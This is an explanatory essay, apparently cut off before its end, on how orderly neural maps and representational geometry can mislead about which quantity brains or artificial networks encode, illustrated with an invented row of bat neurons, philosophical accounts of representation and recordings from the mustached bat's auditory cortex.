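# What a neural map represents: how orderly structure can mislead about the quantity encoded, in brains and in artificial networks

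## What a neural map is, and why its label is uncertain

A neural map is an arrangement of neurons in which the preferred stimulus changes in an orderly way with position. For example, as an electrode moves across a mammal's auditory cortex, it can record from neurons that respond best to progressively higher tones. *Topological Maps and Brain Computations From Low to High* (2022), a survey based on brain scans and electrode recordings, found straightforward maps of vision, hearing or the body in almost 50% of the human neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain.

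Researchers have to name the quantity that a map of this kind represents themselves, because the tissue has no marked scale like a thermometer's. The same difficulty has come up for language models, the artificial networks behind chatbots, whose internal states for the months of the year fall on a circle. Such order can help establish which quantity a brain or a network represents, but it can also mislead, depending first of all on how researchers measure it.

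### Tuning curves, maps and probes

To find out what a neuron responds to, an experimenter usually picks a simple stimulus, such as a pure tone or a moving bar, varies one property and counts the neuron's spikes (the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal). A plot of the response against that property is called a tuning curve. On the standard reading, which *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) sets out for the eye, a flat curve means that the neuron does not encode the property, and a peak means that it is selective for the value at the peak. That value is called the neuron's preferred stimulus, meaning only that the neuron fires most there. The classic example in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) comes from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings in cats. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical area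 to receive signals from the eyes) had a bell-shaped tuning curve for the orientation of an edge, firing most at one angle and less on either side.

The experimenter chooses the variable on a tuning curve's horizontal axis before the recording starts. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* states that a researcher typically must guess which feature the neurons encode before testing the guess. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (2024), on how neurons might encode uncertainty, likewise notes that the experimenter typically chooses the variables in such plots. A tuning curve that shows a neuron's response changing with the chosen variable therefore doesn't rule out that another variable would describe the response equally well.

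*Computational maps in the brain* (1987), the review that popularised the term "computational map", defined a map as an array in which the tuning of neighbouring neurons for some parameter varies systematically. A topographic map preserves the layout of a sensory surface. For example, neighbouring neurons in V1 respond to neighbouring places in the visual field (Noda, Aschauer and colleagues, 2024, *Representational maps in the brain*), so this map is in effect a stretched copy of the retina. The auditory cortex has a tonotopic map, which runs from low to high sound frequency. It is also topographic, because the cochlea in the inner ear already sorts sounds by frequency along its length.

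A feature map is ordered by a property of the stimulus that has no location on the sensory surface. No strip of the retina handles only vertical edges, yet as an electrode advances through a cat's V1, the preferred orientation gradually turns through all 180 degrees. This orientation map lies within the larger topographic map, and it is the main example in *What, if anything, are topological maps for?* (Wilson and Bednar, 2015). Usage of "topographic" varies, and *Detecting and Quantifying Topography in Neural Maps* (Yarrow, Razak and colleagues, 2014) applies the word to any ordered arrangement, whatever property it follows.

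A probe gets at a variable by another route and ignores position altogether. Suppose a researcher records n neurons, or n units of an artificial network, during many inputs for which the value of some variable y is known. Each input yields a list of n activity levels, r. The probe is a simple statistical model, most often a weighted sum:

ŷ = w · r + b

The researcher adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the estimate ŷ is as close as possible to the known values, then tests it on inputs that weren't used for fitting. Neuroscientists call the same tool a decoder. Kriegeskorte and Wei explain that, geometrically, a linear decoder projects the whole pattern of activity onto one axis and reads off its position. A good score means that a weighted sum of the activity is enough to recover the variable, at least for inputs like those tested.

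### From order to content

Researchers infer a map's content (what it represents) by reasoning that if position in the tissue varies smoothly with X, the map represents X. The formal description of a map in Yarrow and colleagues shows where this inference is weak. Every unit (a neuron or a small patch of tissue) has a position, which the researcher measures, and a label, such as a characteristic frequency, which the researcher assigns from the unit's responses. Order is a relation between positions and labels, and a different set of labels may be related to the same positions in just as orderly a way.

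Consider an invented row of ten neurons in a bat's brain. Their preferred sound frequencies rise in equal steps from 60.0 to 61.8 kHz. A sound of frequency f has the wavelength λ = c/f, where c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second in air. Suppose also that the bat always calls at exactly f₀ = 60 kHz and listens for the echo. An approaching target raises the frequency of the echo, which is the Doppler shift. If the bat keeps still and the target approaches at speed v, then

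f = f₀ (c + v) / (c − v), and so v = c (f − f₀) / (f + f₀).

Every preferred frequency in the row therefore has exactly one wavelength and one target speed to go with it.

| Neuron | Preferred frequency (kHz) | Wavelength (mm) | Target speed, call fixed at 60 kHz (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 5.717 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 60.2 | 5.698 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 60.4 | 5.679 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 60.6 | 5.660 | 1.71 |
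| 5 | 60.8 | 5.641 | 2.27 |
| 6 | 61.0 | 5.623 | 2.83 |
| 7 | 61.2 | 5.605 | 3.40 |
| 8 | 61.4 | 5.586 | 3.96 |
| 9 | 61.6 | 5.568 | 4.51 |
| 10 | 61.8 | 5.550 | 5.07 |

Along the row, frequency rises, wavelength falls and target speed rises. Suppose two experimenters recorded the same neurons responding in the same way. One, who played tones to the bat, would publish a frequency map. The other, who kept the bat's call fixed and moved targets towards the bat, would find ten clean tuning curves for speed and publish a speed map.

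The general statement is short. Let p be position and x the variable that the experimenter varied, and suppose that the position of the neuron preferring x is p = g(x), with g monotonic, that is, always rising or always falling. Let y be any other variable that is a strictly monotonic function of x over the stimuli tested, y = h(x). Then h has an inverse, x = h⁻¹(y), and

p = g(h⁻¹(y)).

A monotonic function of a monotonic function is monotonic, so position is also an orderly function of y = h(x). Written in terms of y, a tuning curve R(x) that peaks at x* becomes R(h⁻¹(y)), which peaks at h(x*). *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* contains the related result that when the quantity neurons represent is a deterministic function of the one in the experiment, the population is tuned to both.

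Better statistics do not remove the problem. Yarrow and colleagues compared seven numerical measures of order, meant to replace judgement by eye. For each measure, they shuffled the labels among the neurons many times and counted how often a shuffled arrangement was more orderly than the real one. One of the seven, topological correlation, uses only the rank order of the labels. Replacing frequency with wavelength or speed in the table leaves the size of every difference in rank unchanged, so the score and its significance are also unchanged. A measure that uses the actual distances between labels would change, but only slightly for the ten-neuron row, because the three quantities are nearly linear functions of one another over so narrow a band. It is also unclear whether a straighter line would be strong evidence for a label, since a brain need not lay out a quantity in equal steps.

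Researchers do revise the labels they give neural maps. They have regarded the barn owl's optic tectum, a midbrain structure, as a map of space, but Fitzpatrick and Ulanovsky (2014), in *Editorial overview*, report recent evidence that it instead maps saliency, which is how much the sights and sounds at each location stand out. If an experiment varied only the location of the stimulus, a map of saliency across locations would look much like a map of space.

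### Relabelling, confounding and idle order

Frequency and wavelength, in the table, are two names for one ordering. Using one name where the other would fit equally well is relabelling. In air at a steady temperature, a sound's frequency determines its wavelength, so no recording made there could show that one name is more accurate. (Sound travels almost three times as fast in helium, so a sound of the same frequency has a longer wavelength there. Its period is still 1/f.) Relabelling is often harmless, because the predicted response to every sound is the same under either name. It does harm when someone infers from a name more than the ordering supports, for example by concluding from the word "wavelength" that the bat's brain measures lengths.

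Frequency and target speed, by contrast, vary together because the bat in the example never changes its call. An experimenter can break this link by changing the call to 61.0 kHz. The sixth neuron, which seemed to prefer targets approaching at 2.83 metres per second, then responds best to the echo from a stationary target, and the first neuron prefers a target receding at 2.83 metres per second. Only the frequency labels remain correct. Frequency and speed were confounded, meaning that they varied together only in the stimuli tested. Such a test need not always favour frequency, since some real bats have neurons that respond to a pairing of call and echo.

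Yarrow and colleagues checked for something similar in pallid bats, which hunt by listening for the noises that insects make on the ground. They analysed 211 neurons from the primary auditory cortex of eight animals. One cluster of neurons showed significant order by preferred frequency in all eight, and also by azimuth, the horizontal direction of the sound source. If the direction map were a by-product of the frequency map, a neuron's preferred frequency should have predicted its preferred direction. Within the cluster, it did so in only one bat and not in the pooled data. With 14 to 36 neurons recorded per animal, the analysis could have missed a weak link in any single bat, so the pooled result is stronger evidence.

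The difference in loudness between the two ears is a rival label that is harder to dismiss than frequency. In three of the four bats with the relevant data, the same cluster was also ordered by this difference, and the direction of a sound source is one of its main causes. Ruling out frequency therefore does not settle whether direction or loudness difference is the better label for the map.

A correctly labelled map can also mislead if nothing downstream uses its layout. In a thought experiment, Wilson and Bednar take an orderly orientation map and move each neuron to a random place on the sheet, keeping every connection intact. The wires become longer, but the scattered network computes the same thing as the orderly one unless some property of the signals, perhaps their delay, depends on how far they travel. Order that could be removed this way without consequence is idle order. Rodents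 show at least that sharp tuning doesn't require order. Their V1 neurons are highly selective for orientation and together cover every angle, yet the preferences of neighbouring neurons are at most weakly correlated.

Even if the layout of an orientation map has no function, its neurons are still tuned to orientation and carry information about it. But the layout is then not evidence that the brain uses orientation. Researchers disagree about how many maps have layouts with no function. Fitzpatrick and Ulanovsky describe opinions ranging from maps being fundamental to neural coding to maps being little more than by-products of development. The disputed cases include ocular-dominance columns, the patches of V1 that respond mainly to one eye.

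### Networks whose units have no position

In most artificial networks the inference from position cannot even start. A hidden layer, one that lies between input and output, computes a sum over its units:

Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

Here x is the input, wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and the constant of unit j, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and aⱼ holds the unit's outgoing weights. The terms of a sum can be added in any order, so renumbering the units doesn't change the function the layer computes, as long as each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states this as a symmetry. So unit 17 is no closer to unit 18 than to unit 400. Convolutional image networks are a partial exception. Each of their channels applies one filter at every place in the image, and the units within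 a channel keep the image's layout. But the order of the channels is still arbitrary, as *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) points out.

In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) measured this lack of order. They assigned the units of an ordinary vision transformer, a network that classifies images, to a 16-by-24 grid. The 16 most active units for each of 20 image classes lay 10.599 grid steps apart on average, compared with 10.618 for units chosen at random.

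An orderly layout requires something extra in training. Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, arranged units on a sheet and added a term to the training objective that favours similarity between the sheet of weights and a blurred copy of itself. Image and language models trained this way developed brain-like layouts. In Ranka and colleagues' network, a strong term of a related kind reduced the average distance to 9.948, about 6% below that of the ordinary network. This effect is small and comes from a workshop paper that used a single image collection.

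An ordinary network does have a representational geometry, the pattern of distances between the activity states that different inputs evoke. Treat the activities of n units as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, so that input i gives the point f(i). The distance between two inputs is then

d(i, j) = ‖f(i) − f(j)‖,

and the table of all such distances describes the geometry. Kriegeskorte and Wei illustrate it with two neurons whose responses to the orientation of an edge rise and fall as sine waves, a quarter of a cycle apart. As the edge turns, the point for their joint activity travels round a perfect circle, wherever in the tissue the two neurons happen to sit. Renumbering the neurons leaves every distance unchanged. So does rotating the whole set of points, even though a rotation scrambles the individual tuning curves, a fact that *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) treats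 as a warning against reading function from single neurons.

The geometry of a neural map depends on how broadly the neurons are tuned as well as on the variable they encode. For example, two populations can both encode the orientation of an edge, one with broad tuning and one with narrow tuning. With broad tuning, edges 30° apart evoke much more similar activity than edges 90° apart, and the loop that the activity traces as the edge rotates lies nearly flat. With narrow tuning, the activity may differ equally for both pairs, and the loop winds through many dimensions.

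Like positions, distances don't identify the quantity encoded. The ten bat neurons produce the same table of distances whether the experimenter lists the inputs by frequency or by target speed. However, relations among neurons do retain some information about labels. Lässig (2026), in *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons*, used a network that receives only the correlations among 512 neurons of mouse visual cortex and estimates the preferred orientation of each. The mean error was 25°, compared with 41° for the best constant guess. The network could tell horizontal from vertical preferences for 79% of neurons, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common preference, but it could not resolve the oblique angles.

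The method works because the real ring of orientations is uneven. Neurons that prefer the dominant orientation respond more alike than the rest. On a perfectly even ring the method would have failed, since such a ring looks the same when turned. Lässig, not the method, specified that the quantity to recover was orientation.

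## What makes a map represent one quantity and not another

The ten neurons in the invented bat's brain are tuned to echo frequency and, as long as the bat calls at 60 kHz, equally well to target speed. Deciding which quantity they represent requires a theory of what makes brain activity about one thing and not another. Philosophers have mostly proposed that a signal is about whatever it reliably correlates with, whatever it resembles in structure, or whatever the rest of the brain uses it to deal with.

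### Correlation

On the simplest account, a signal represents whatever it reliably correlates with, as the height of a mercury column correlates with temperature. Oxford University Press's *Box Extension 14.1*, a textbook supplement on the mustached bat, uses "indicating" in this sense for the relation between an echo's frequency and the bat's approach velocity.

Information theory puts a number on the relation. The mutual information between a response R and a variable X is

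I(R; X) = H(X) − H(X | R),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits and H(X | R) is the uncertainty left once R is known. Suppose that the ten echo frequencies are equally likely and that the row responds without noise. The uncertainty is then log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and the row removes all of it. With the call fixed, each frequency goes with one speed, so the row also carries 3.32 bits about speed, and correlation can't separate the labels.

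Now suppose the bat calls at either 60.0 or 61.0 kHz, with equal probability and regardless of the echo frequency, and we sort the speeds into steps of about 0.57 metres per second. The uncertainty about speed rises to 3.82 bits. Each echo frequency is compatible with two speeds, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the row carries 2.82 bits about speed. It still carries 3.32 bits about echo frequency.

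The neurons' firing correlates more closely with frequency than with speed, but it still carries a good deal of information about speed, so an account based on correlation needs a rule that only the strongest correlation counts. That rule is awkward because an echo reaches the neurons only through vibrations in the ear, and their firing must correlate with those vibrations at least as closely as with the sound in the air. Applied strictly, the rule would imply that every map represents something in the body rather than something in the outside world.

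The account also has trouble explaining how a neuron can misrepresent a stimulus. Suppose that the sixth neuron, tuned to 61.0 kHz, fires as strongly to a loud tone at 61.2 kHz as to a quiet one at 61.0 kHz. We would normally say that the neuron misrepresents the loud tone, but correlation alone gives no reason to prefer this description, because the neuron's firing correlates perfectly with "61.0 kHz, or loud and 61.2 kHz". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

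Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, objects that when neuroscientists say a neuron encodes an experimental parameter, the code depends on details of the experiment that the spike count doesn't carry. For example, a burst from the sixth neuron goes with a different target speed for each call frequency. The experimenter knows the call frequency, but it can't be recovered from the burst. The burst doesn't identify a frequency either if a louder tone of another frequency can produce the same burst. "This neuron encodes speed" may therefore accurately report a correlation in one set-up, but the further claim that the brain reads the speed off the spikes is doubtful.

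This argument is strongest against single neurons considered alone. A circuit that receives signals from both the call and the echo could compute the speed, and Suga (1989), in *Principles of auditory information-processing*, describes neurons in the mustached bat that are sensitive to the mismatch between the two. Such neurons don't resolve Brette's further objection that codes carry information only by reference to things whose meaning is already known. The bat, unlike an experimenter, has no table showing which spikes go with which speeds. Brette concludes that perceptual systems must build their information from relations between sensory signals and actions, and that neural codes cannot represent relations because they have no structure.

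### Resemblance

A neural map does have structure, and on the resemblance account the structure is what represents. Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, a preprint, sets out a deliberately permissive definition of structural similarity. Call the physical thing that does the representing the vehicle. Each part of the vehicle must pair with exactly one part of the target, and there must be one relation R among the vehicle's parts and one relation R* among the target's parts such that

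vₐ R v_b → tₐ R* t_b.

In the row, vₐ and v_b are neurons and R is "lies further along than". The conditional is true of all 45 pairs of neurons whether the target is the set of echo frequencies, where R* is "is higher than", or the set of speeds with the call fixed, where R* is "is faster than". It would also be true of all 45 if someone paired the neurons with ten mountains in order of height. To exclude pairings like the one with mountains, Facchin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) counts only resemblances that the system can exploit.

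Facchin adds three conditions from the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski. The resemblance must guide action, so that a closer resemblance makes success more likely. It must be able to guide action even when the target is not acting on the system, as when someone uses a street map to plan a walk through a distant city. And the system must be able to detect errors, as a walker does by getting lost.

Facchin argues that neural maps fail these conditions. Like Wilson and Bednar, he uses a thought experiment about moving neurons without changing their connections, and he concludes that the layout of the brain's map of the body doesn't guide action. He also cites an experiment by Hartmann and colleagues, who fitted rats with infrared sensors connected to the body map. In some rats the connections followed the map's order, with the front sensor feeding the region for the head, and in others the order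 was scrambled. The rats with scrambled connections learned more slowly but eventually found infrared light equally well. This is weaker evidence than the thought experiment suggests, because the scrambling changed which sensor fed each neuron but didn't move the neurons. Facchin notes this complication but sets it aside. Slower learning also counts as a difference in success.

His other argument concerns the pairing of parts. Neurons in MT, a motion-sensitive visual area, respond to a stimulus's position, size, speed and depth cues as well as its direction. Place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when a rat is in a particular spot, also respond to odours and the timing of events. As the motor cortex develops, more sites come to control more than one limb, and movement improves. If each such site makes the resemblance worse, then performance improves as the resemblance worsens, which is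 the opposite of what action guidance requires.

Facchin argues that this creates a dilemma for philosophers who hold that neuroscience explains behaviour by mechanisms and that representations are working parts of those mechanisms. These philosophers rely on structural representations because the same physical shape both has effects and carries the content. If brains contain no structural representations, they can either keep the mechanisms and give up representations, or keep talking of representations as a convenient description without claiming that they are parts of the mechanism.

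The best reply is that the resemblance lies in how neurons affect one another. In the hippocampus, if one place cell tends to activate another, the two cells prefer places that are close together. Altering this relation would alter what the circuit does, so the argument about layout doesn't apply. Facchin grants this for the sake of argument and objects instead that each cell responds to many things. But the reply doesn't require each cell to represent only one thing. Shea defines a structural representation as a collection of representations in which a relation among the vehicles represents a relation among the things represented. These representations could be patterns of activity across many cells, and a pattern may single out a place even if no cell in it does.

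Facchin answers that such a collection is an abstraction, because its members can't all be active at once, whereas the parts of a mechanism are concrete. That seems hasty, since the connections through which one pattern leads to the next are concrete and always present. He also allows that resemblance between a whole set of states and a whole domain might determine what each state is about. So even if the dilemma is sound, resemblance may still help determine content, though it can't determine whether the row represents frequency or speed when the row resembles both.

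### What the signal is for

Akins (1996), in *Of Sensory Systems and the 'Aboutness' of Mental States*, argued that real senses often provide neither the correlation nor the resemblance that philosophers expected of them. *The Philosophy of Temperature Perception* (van Westen, 2023) describes three requirements of the "traditional view" she attacked. Each signal must occur when and only when a particular stimulus is present, the signals together must mirror the structure of external events, and the sense must report those events without exaggerating or omitting anything.

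Akins tested these demands on the skin's temperature receptors. At steady temperatures, the firing rate of a warm or cold receptor follows a roughly bell-shaped curve, so the same rate can occur at two temperatures. The receptors also fire more strongly while the temperature is changing, so the same temperature can produce different rates. They therefore don't meet the first demand. They don't meet the second either, because signals that are ambiguous between temperatures cannot mirror the relations among them. They don't meet the third because the proportions of warm and cold receptors vary over the body, and their signals are exaggerated according to what matters to each part. As a rough illustration, after one hand has been in hot water and the other in cold, the same lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second.

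Akins called such senses narcissistic, meaning that their signals depend on how a stimulus affects the body's interests. An animal whose skin is close to burning has to move, and an exact temperature reading would not help it move sooner. She concluded that researchers should ask what a sense is doing rather than what it is detecting, and that sensory signals need not be about external features, even if some thoughts are.

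Part of her case depends on looking at one type of receptor at a time. She considered whether the brain could resolve the ambiguity by adding warm and cold signals together, but objected that this would require knowing the ratio of receptors at every spot on the skin. Van Westen points to a simpler possibility in experiments on mice by Paricio-Montesinos and colleagues (2020). Mice can feel their forepaw warm by 1°C, and they appear to do so through two groups of nerve fibres, one that warmth activates and one that it silences. Cooling doesn't produce this combination. Mice that lacked a cold-sensitive receptor molecule also lacked the silenced fibres, and they could not feel warmth. Other distortions remain, such as a large warm patch feeling hotter than a small one at the same temperature. Van Westen accepts that this is a problem for his view that the sense represents temperature.

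Elder's 1998 reply accepts Akins's question and argues that it leads back to the outside world. It relies on the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that a sensory system's primary function is to help behavioural systems start and steer movements. The steering can succeed only if certain external features are in place. A strategy simple enough to evolve and reliable enough to persist would have to match the steering to those features. Elder added that Akins had overlooked a difference between temperature and distance senses such as vision and smell, for which the details are probably quite different. Echolocation is also a distance sense, so Akins's conclusion about skin may not apply to the bat.

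Millikan's approach can tell whether a map represents speed or frequency, where correlation and resemblance could not. Imagine two perched bats with identical rows of neurons. The first has always called at 60 kHz, and its row controls its legs and wings, so that activity further along the row makes it take off sooner. Taking off early is useful only if something really is approaching fast, so the row represents speed. The second bat's row controls its voice, lowering its call from 60 kHz until the echo returns at 60 kHz, where its hearing is sharpest. For a target approaching at 2.83 metres per second, the bat would have to call at about 59.0 kHz. This adjustment works only if the row's activity matches the frequency of the echo, whatever caused that frequency, so the second bat's row represents frequency.

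Shea's account uses a system's use of a correlation or resemblance to decide whether it counts. A system has what he calls a task function when it robustly produces an outcome that evolution, learning or a similar process has stabilised because of the outcome's effects. The content of a state is then the correlation or structural correspondence that explains how the system performs the task. Van Westen applies an account of this kind to temperature. On his reading, the strong firing during a sudden chill is an early warning of the temperature to come, so it is part of the content rather than a defect. He thinks his remaining disagreement with Akins is partly about words, since she probably wouldn't deny that the receptors carry information that helps explain what the system does.

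How a map is used doesn't always settle which quantity it represents. The bat's early take-off succeeds when something is approaching fast, but also when something dangerous is approaching, and in the bat's past the two may nearly always have occurred together. Facchin raises the further difficulty that neurons have multiple functions, which vary with context and keep changing. People can learn to move about in goggles that turn the visual scene upside down, long after any early training period for their neurons should have ended. If a neuron's function determines what its activity represents, then what it represents can change in adulthood too, so an animal's evolutionary history is an uncertain guide to what its map represents now.

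### A bat run by its instruments

If a map's content depends on what the map controls, a map that controls the muscles in a very simple way may represent little. Akins (1993), in *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?*, raised this possibility in reply to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who had asked what it is like to be a bat. Allen-Hermanson, in *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*, retells her central illustration, in which a tiny pilot, the "wingflapper", sits inside the bat and flies it by reading dials for the target's range, direction and suitability as food, and for the bat's own speed. Each dial corresponds to a region of the auditory cortex. Akins then argued that the pilot is unnecessary, because a fairly simple control system could turn the readings into motor commands, such as a sharp upward turn whenever something large looms ahead. She inferred that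 the bat probably doesn't use its sonar to build representations of objects, and that an animal to which no objects appear may have no point of view.

Allen-Hermanson treats this as an argument from parsimony, in which a panel of instruments explains the bat's behaviour, so nothing supports a richer account. He denies that such a panel is enough. He reads the experiments as showing that bats are not automatons run by reflexes, instincts and short loops from input to output, and that their sensory abilities meet several of the standards philosophers and scientists use to connect representation with consciousness. He concludes that bats are almost certainly conscious, though he doubts that neuroscience will settle what consciousness is. He also acknowledges that Akins offered her view as a reasonable interpretation of the evidence, not as a proof.

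Most of this dispute is about objects and experience, and we can decide which quantity a map represents without resolving it. A dial can represent closing speed even if no pilot reads it, provided that the response it triggers works only at the right closing speed. We do need to resolve the dispute to say whether the map represents the speed of a particular object. If Akins is right, the bat's cortex may encode a speed without attributing it to an insect, a branch or anything else.

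### What to measure

An experimenter who wants to label the row would do different work under each account.

| Account | What to measure | Favours frequency if | Favours speed if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Responses while the call and the target's speed vary independently | Each neuron keeps its preferred echo frequency when the call changes | Each neuron keeps its preferred speed when the call changes |
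| Resemblance | How the neurons affect one another, and what happens when those links change | The links follow similarity in preferred frequency, whatever the call | The links follow similarity in preferred speed, whatever the call |
| Use | Where the output goes, and what has to be true for the resulting behaviour to succeed | The behaviour succeeds only at the right echo frequency | The behaviour succeeds only at the right target speed |

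Researchers can find that a map's activity correlates best with a particular quantity only if they thought to vary that quantity. Suga complained in *Single Unit Analysis in the Auditory Cortex* that studies of hearing had hardly got beyond tonotopic maps when they ignored the sounds an animal relies on.

The use account requires behavioural experiments as well as recordings, and eventually switching the neurons off. Nautilus' *Engineers Build Bat Accelerator to Crack Mystery of Stealth Navigation* describes a behavioural experiment in which researchers lined a flight path with rotating panels to alter the Doppler shift of the echoes. Over three nights, 104 bats flew the whole length. They flew faster on average when the panels turned in the direction of flight, and up to 28% slower when the panels turned against it. The result suggests that bats use the Doppler shift to control their speed.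 It doesn't identify the neurons involved, and a bat could control its speed by keeping the shift within limits, without representing speed itself.

The accounts can also conflict even after everything has been measured. Suppose that the bat whose row controls take-off is perched in front of a stationary object and makes an unusual call at 61.0 kHz. The echo returns at 61.0 kHz, the sixth neuron fires, and the bat takes off needlessly. On the correlation account, the neuron's firing was correct because it occurred at the neuron's usual echo frequency. On the use account, the neuron misrepresented a stationary object as one approaching at 2.83 metres per second. Recording from the row again would not resolve the disagreement, because both sides already agree on when the neuron fires.

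## Recordings from auditory cortex: frequency maps and the bat's echo maps

The invented row of ten neurons has real counterparts in the mustached bat, a Central American species that hunts flying insects by echolocation. Nobuo Suga and his colleagues recorded from this bat's auditory cortex and labelled several areas as maps of a target's speed or distance. They measured only the neurons' positions, the sounds played and the resulting spikes. Inferring that an area maps speed or distance also requires facts about echoes and how the bat uses its voice, and the inference is safer for distance than for speed.

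### Building a map one site at a time

To map an auditory area, an experimenter lowers a fine electrode into the cortex, usually of an anaesthetised animal, and plays tones of many frequencies and loudness levels at each recording site. Macias, Bakshi and Smotherman (2019), in *Laminar Organization of FM Direction Selectivity*, did this along 64 electrode tracks in six bats and found that tuning changed little with depth, so a flat map of the cortical surface leaves out little information about tuning. Researchers usually label each site by its best frequency, which *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* defines as the frequency that excites the neuron at the lowest loudness.

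The recordings behind these maps are sparse. Hoffmann, Firzlaff and colleagues (2008), in *The auditory cortex of the bat Phyllostomus discolor*, recorded from 849 single neurons and small clusters in ten bats, whose auditory cortex measures roughly 5 by 7 millimetres. That is two or three recordings per square millimetre in each animal. Suga (1988), in *What Does Single-Unit Analysis in the Auditory Cortex Tell Us*, roughly estimates that a square millimetre contains about 125,000 neurons. Whoever draws the map has to fill in the gaps between recordings, and Yarrow and colleagues show one set of recordings drawn in three ways that look orderly to different degrees.

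Their statistical test avoids the drawing. In its simplest version, it takes every pair of neurons i and j and computes the distance between their positions, dᵢⱼ = ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖, and the difference between their labels, eᵢⱼ = |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The score is the correlation between the two lists,

C = Σ (dᵢⱼ − d̄)(eᵢⱼ − ē) / √[Σ (dᵢⱼ − d̄)² · Σ (eᵢⱼ − ē)²],

where d̄ and ē are the averages over all pairs. C is high if neurons that lie far apart also have very different labels. Shuffling the labels among the neurons then shows how high C gets by chance.

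For the invented row, whose neurons are evenly spaced in the tissue, the probability of a perfect score by chance can be calculated exactly. Ten labels can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, and only the true order and its mirror image give C = 1, so a random shuffle would score this high about once in 1.8 million tries. Four neurons have only 24 arrangements, two of which are perfect, so the probability is 2/24, or about 8%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Perfect order along a short electrode track can therefore be weak evidence of a map.

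With many neurons, by contrast, even quite loose order passes the test. Yarrow and colleagues pooled data from eight pallid bats by comparing distances only within each animal, so they did not have to align the brains. In the cluster that was ordered by several properties at once, C was significant for all three: 0.27 for preferred frequency, 0.30 for the direction of the sound and 0.25 for the difference in loudness between the ears. Direction scored highest, but the shuffling compares each property with chance, not with the other properties, so its lead of 0.03 over frequency does not establish that direction is the better label.

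Many neurons in this cluster have no peak for direction, because their response climbs as the source moves to one side and then levels off. Yarrow and colleagues also chose to label each neuron with the direction at which its response reached half the maximum. This convention is reasonable, but the resulting map shows the directions at which responses change, not those that evoke the strongest responses.

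### Order inherited from the cochlea

The order in a frequency map originates in the ear, before the signal reaches the brain. Sound vibrates the basilar membrane, a strip running the length of the cochlea, and different parts of the strip respond to different frequencies. The preferred frequency rises from the apex, the inner tip of the cochlea's spiral, to the base, as *Modeling the tonotopic map using a two-dimensional array of neural oscillators* describes. Hair cells along the strip convert the vibration into nerve signals. The nerve fibres carrying these signals keep their order, and the same sequence of frequencies reappears in the brainstem, midbrain, thalamus and cortex.

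A tonotopic map, or frequency map, is good evidence about how a cortical area is wired but poor evidence about what it computes. An area that computed how abruptly sounds begin would need input from many frequencies, and that input arrives already sorted by frequency. As long as neighbouring fibres connected to neighbouring neurons, the area would have a frequency map. An area that compared the loudness of sounds at the two ears would have one for the same reason.

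Suga calls the tonotopic map "epithelial", after the sheet of sensory cells it comes from, and the other auditory maps "computational". Only frequency has an axis in the ear. No place on the basilar membrane corresponds to a delay of five milliseconds between two sounds, so neurons tuned to that delay must get their tuning from some comparison in the brain. An orderly row of delay-tuned neurons is therefore more informative than a frequency map, but it doesn't show whether the order has a function. One possible reason Suga gives for such maps is simply that the mechanism producing different tunings happens to vary systematically from place to place.

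### The mustached bat's call and its maps

Each call begins with a long tone at a constant frequency (CF) and ends with a short downward sweep (FM, for frequency-modulated). Both parts have four harmonics, at a basic frequency and at two, three and four times that frequency. A call therefore has eight components, numbered CF₁ to CF₄ and FM₁ to FM₄. The second harmonic is the loudest. CF₂ is at about 61 kHz, and FM₂ falls from there to about 49 kHz. Because the echo returns while the bat is still calling, up to 16 components can reach the ear together.

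The long tone concentrates its energy at one frequency, so a small shift in the echo's frequency is easy to detect. The sweep is brief and spreads its energy over many frequencies, which makes it better for timing. Suga (1989), in *Principles of Auditory Information-Processing Derived from Neuroethology*, describes three main cortical areas that process these components.

| Area | What drives its neurons | Range found | Suga's label |
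|---|---|---|---|
| DSCF | Frequency and loudness of the echo's CF₂ | 60.6 to 62.3 kHz; 13 to 98 dB | Target velocity; angle the target subtends |
| CF/CF | The call's CF₁ together with the echo's CF₂ or CF₃ | Doppler shifts of −0.7 to +3.2 kHz (CF₂) or −1.1 to +4.8 kHz (CF₃) | Relative velocity, −2 to +9 m/s |
| FM-FM | The call's FM₁ followed by the echo's FM₂, FM₃ or FM₄ | Delays of 0.4 to 18 ms | Target distance, 7 to 310 cm |

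The DSCF ("Doppler-shifted constant frequency") area takes up a large share of the primary auditory cortex, although it covers a frequency band less than 2 kHz wide. The other two areas consist of combination-sensitive neurons, which respond weakly to either of two sounds alone and strongly to the pair.

Of the labels in the table, distance is the easiest to defend. An echo travels to the target and back, so, as a lecture from the Weizmann Institute (2016) puts it, the distance is

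R = cT / 2,

where T is the delay and c the speed of sound. With c at 343 metres per second, 18 milliseconds gives 3.09 metres and 0.4 milliseconds gives 7 centimetres. In air at a steady temperature, nothing the bat does can change this relation. It can call higher, lower, louder or more often, and an echo that arrives after 18 milliseconds will still have come from about three metres away. "Delay" and "distance" are close to being two names for one ordering, like frequency and wavelength.

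For speed, the lecture uses a close approximation to the Doppler formula given for the invented row,

f_r = f_e (1 + 2v/c),

where f_e is the call's frequency, f_r the echo's and v the closing speed. A shift of 1 kHz in a 61 kHz call therefore corresponds to

v = 343 × 1 / (2 × 61) ≈ 2.8 metres per second.

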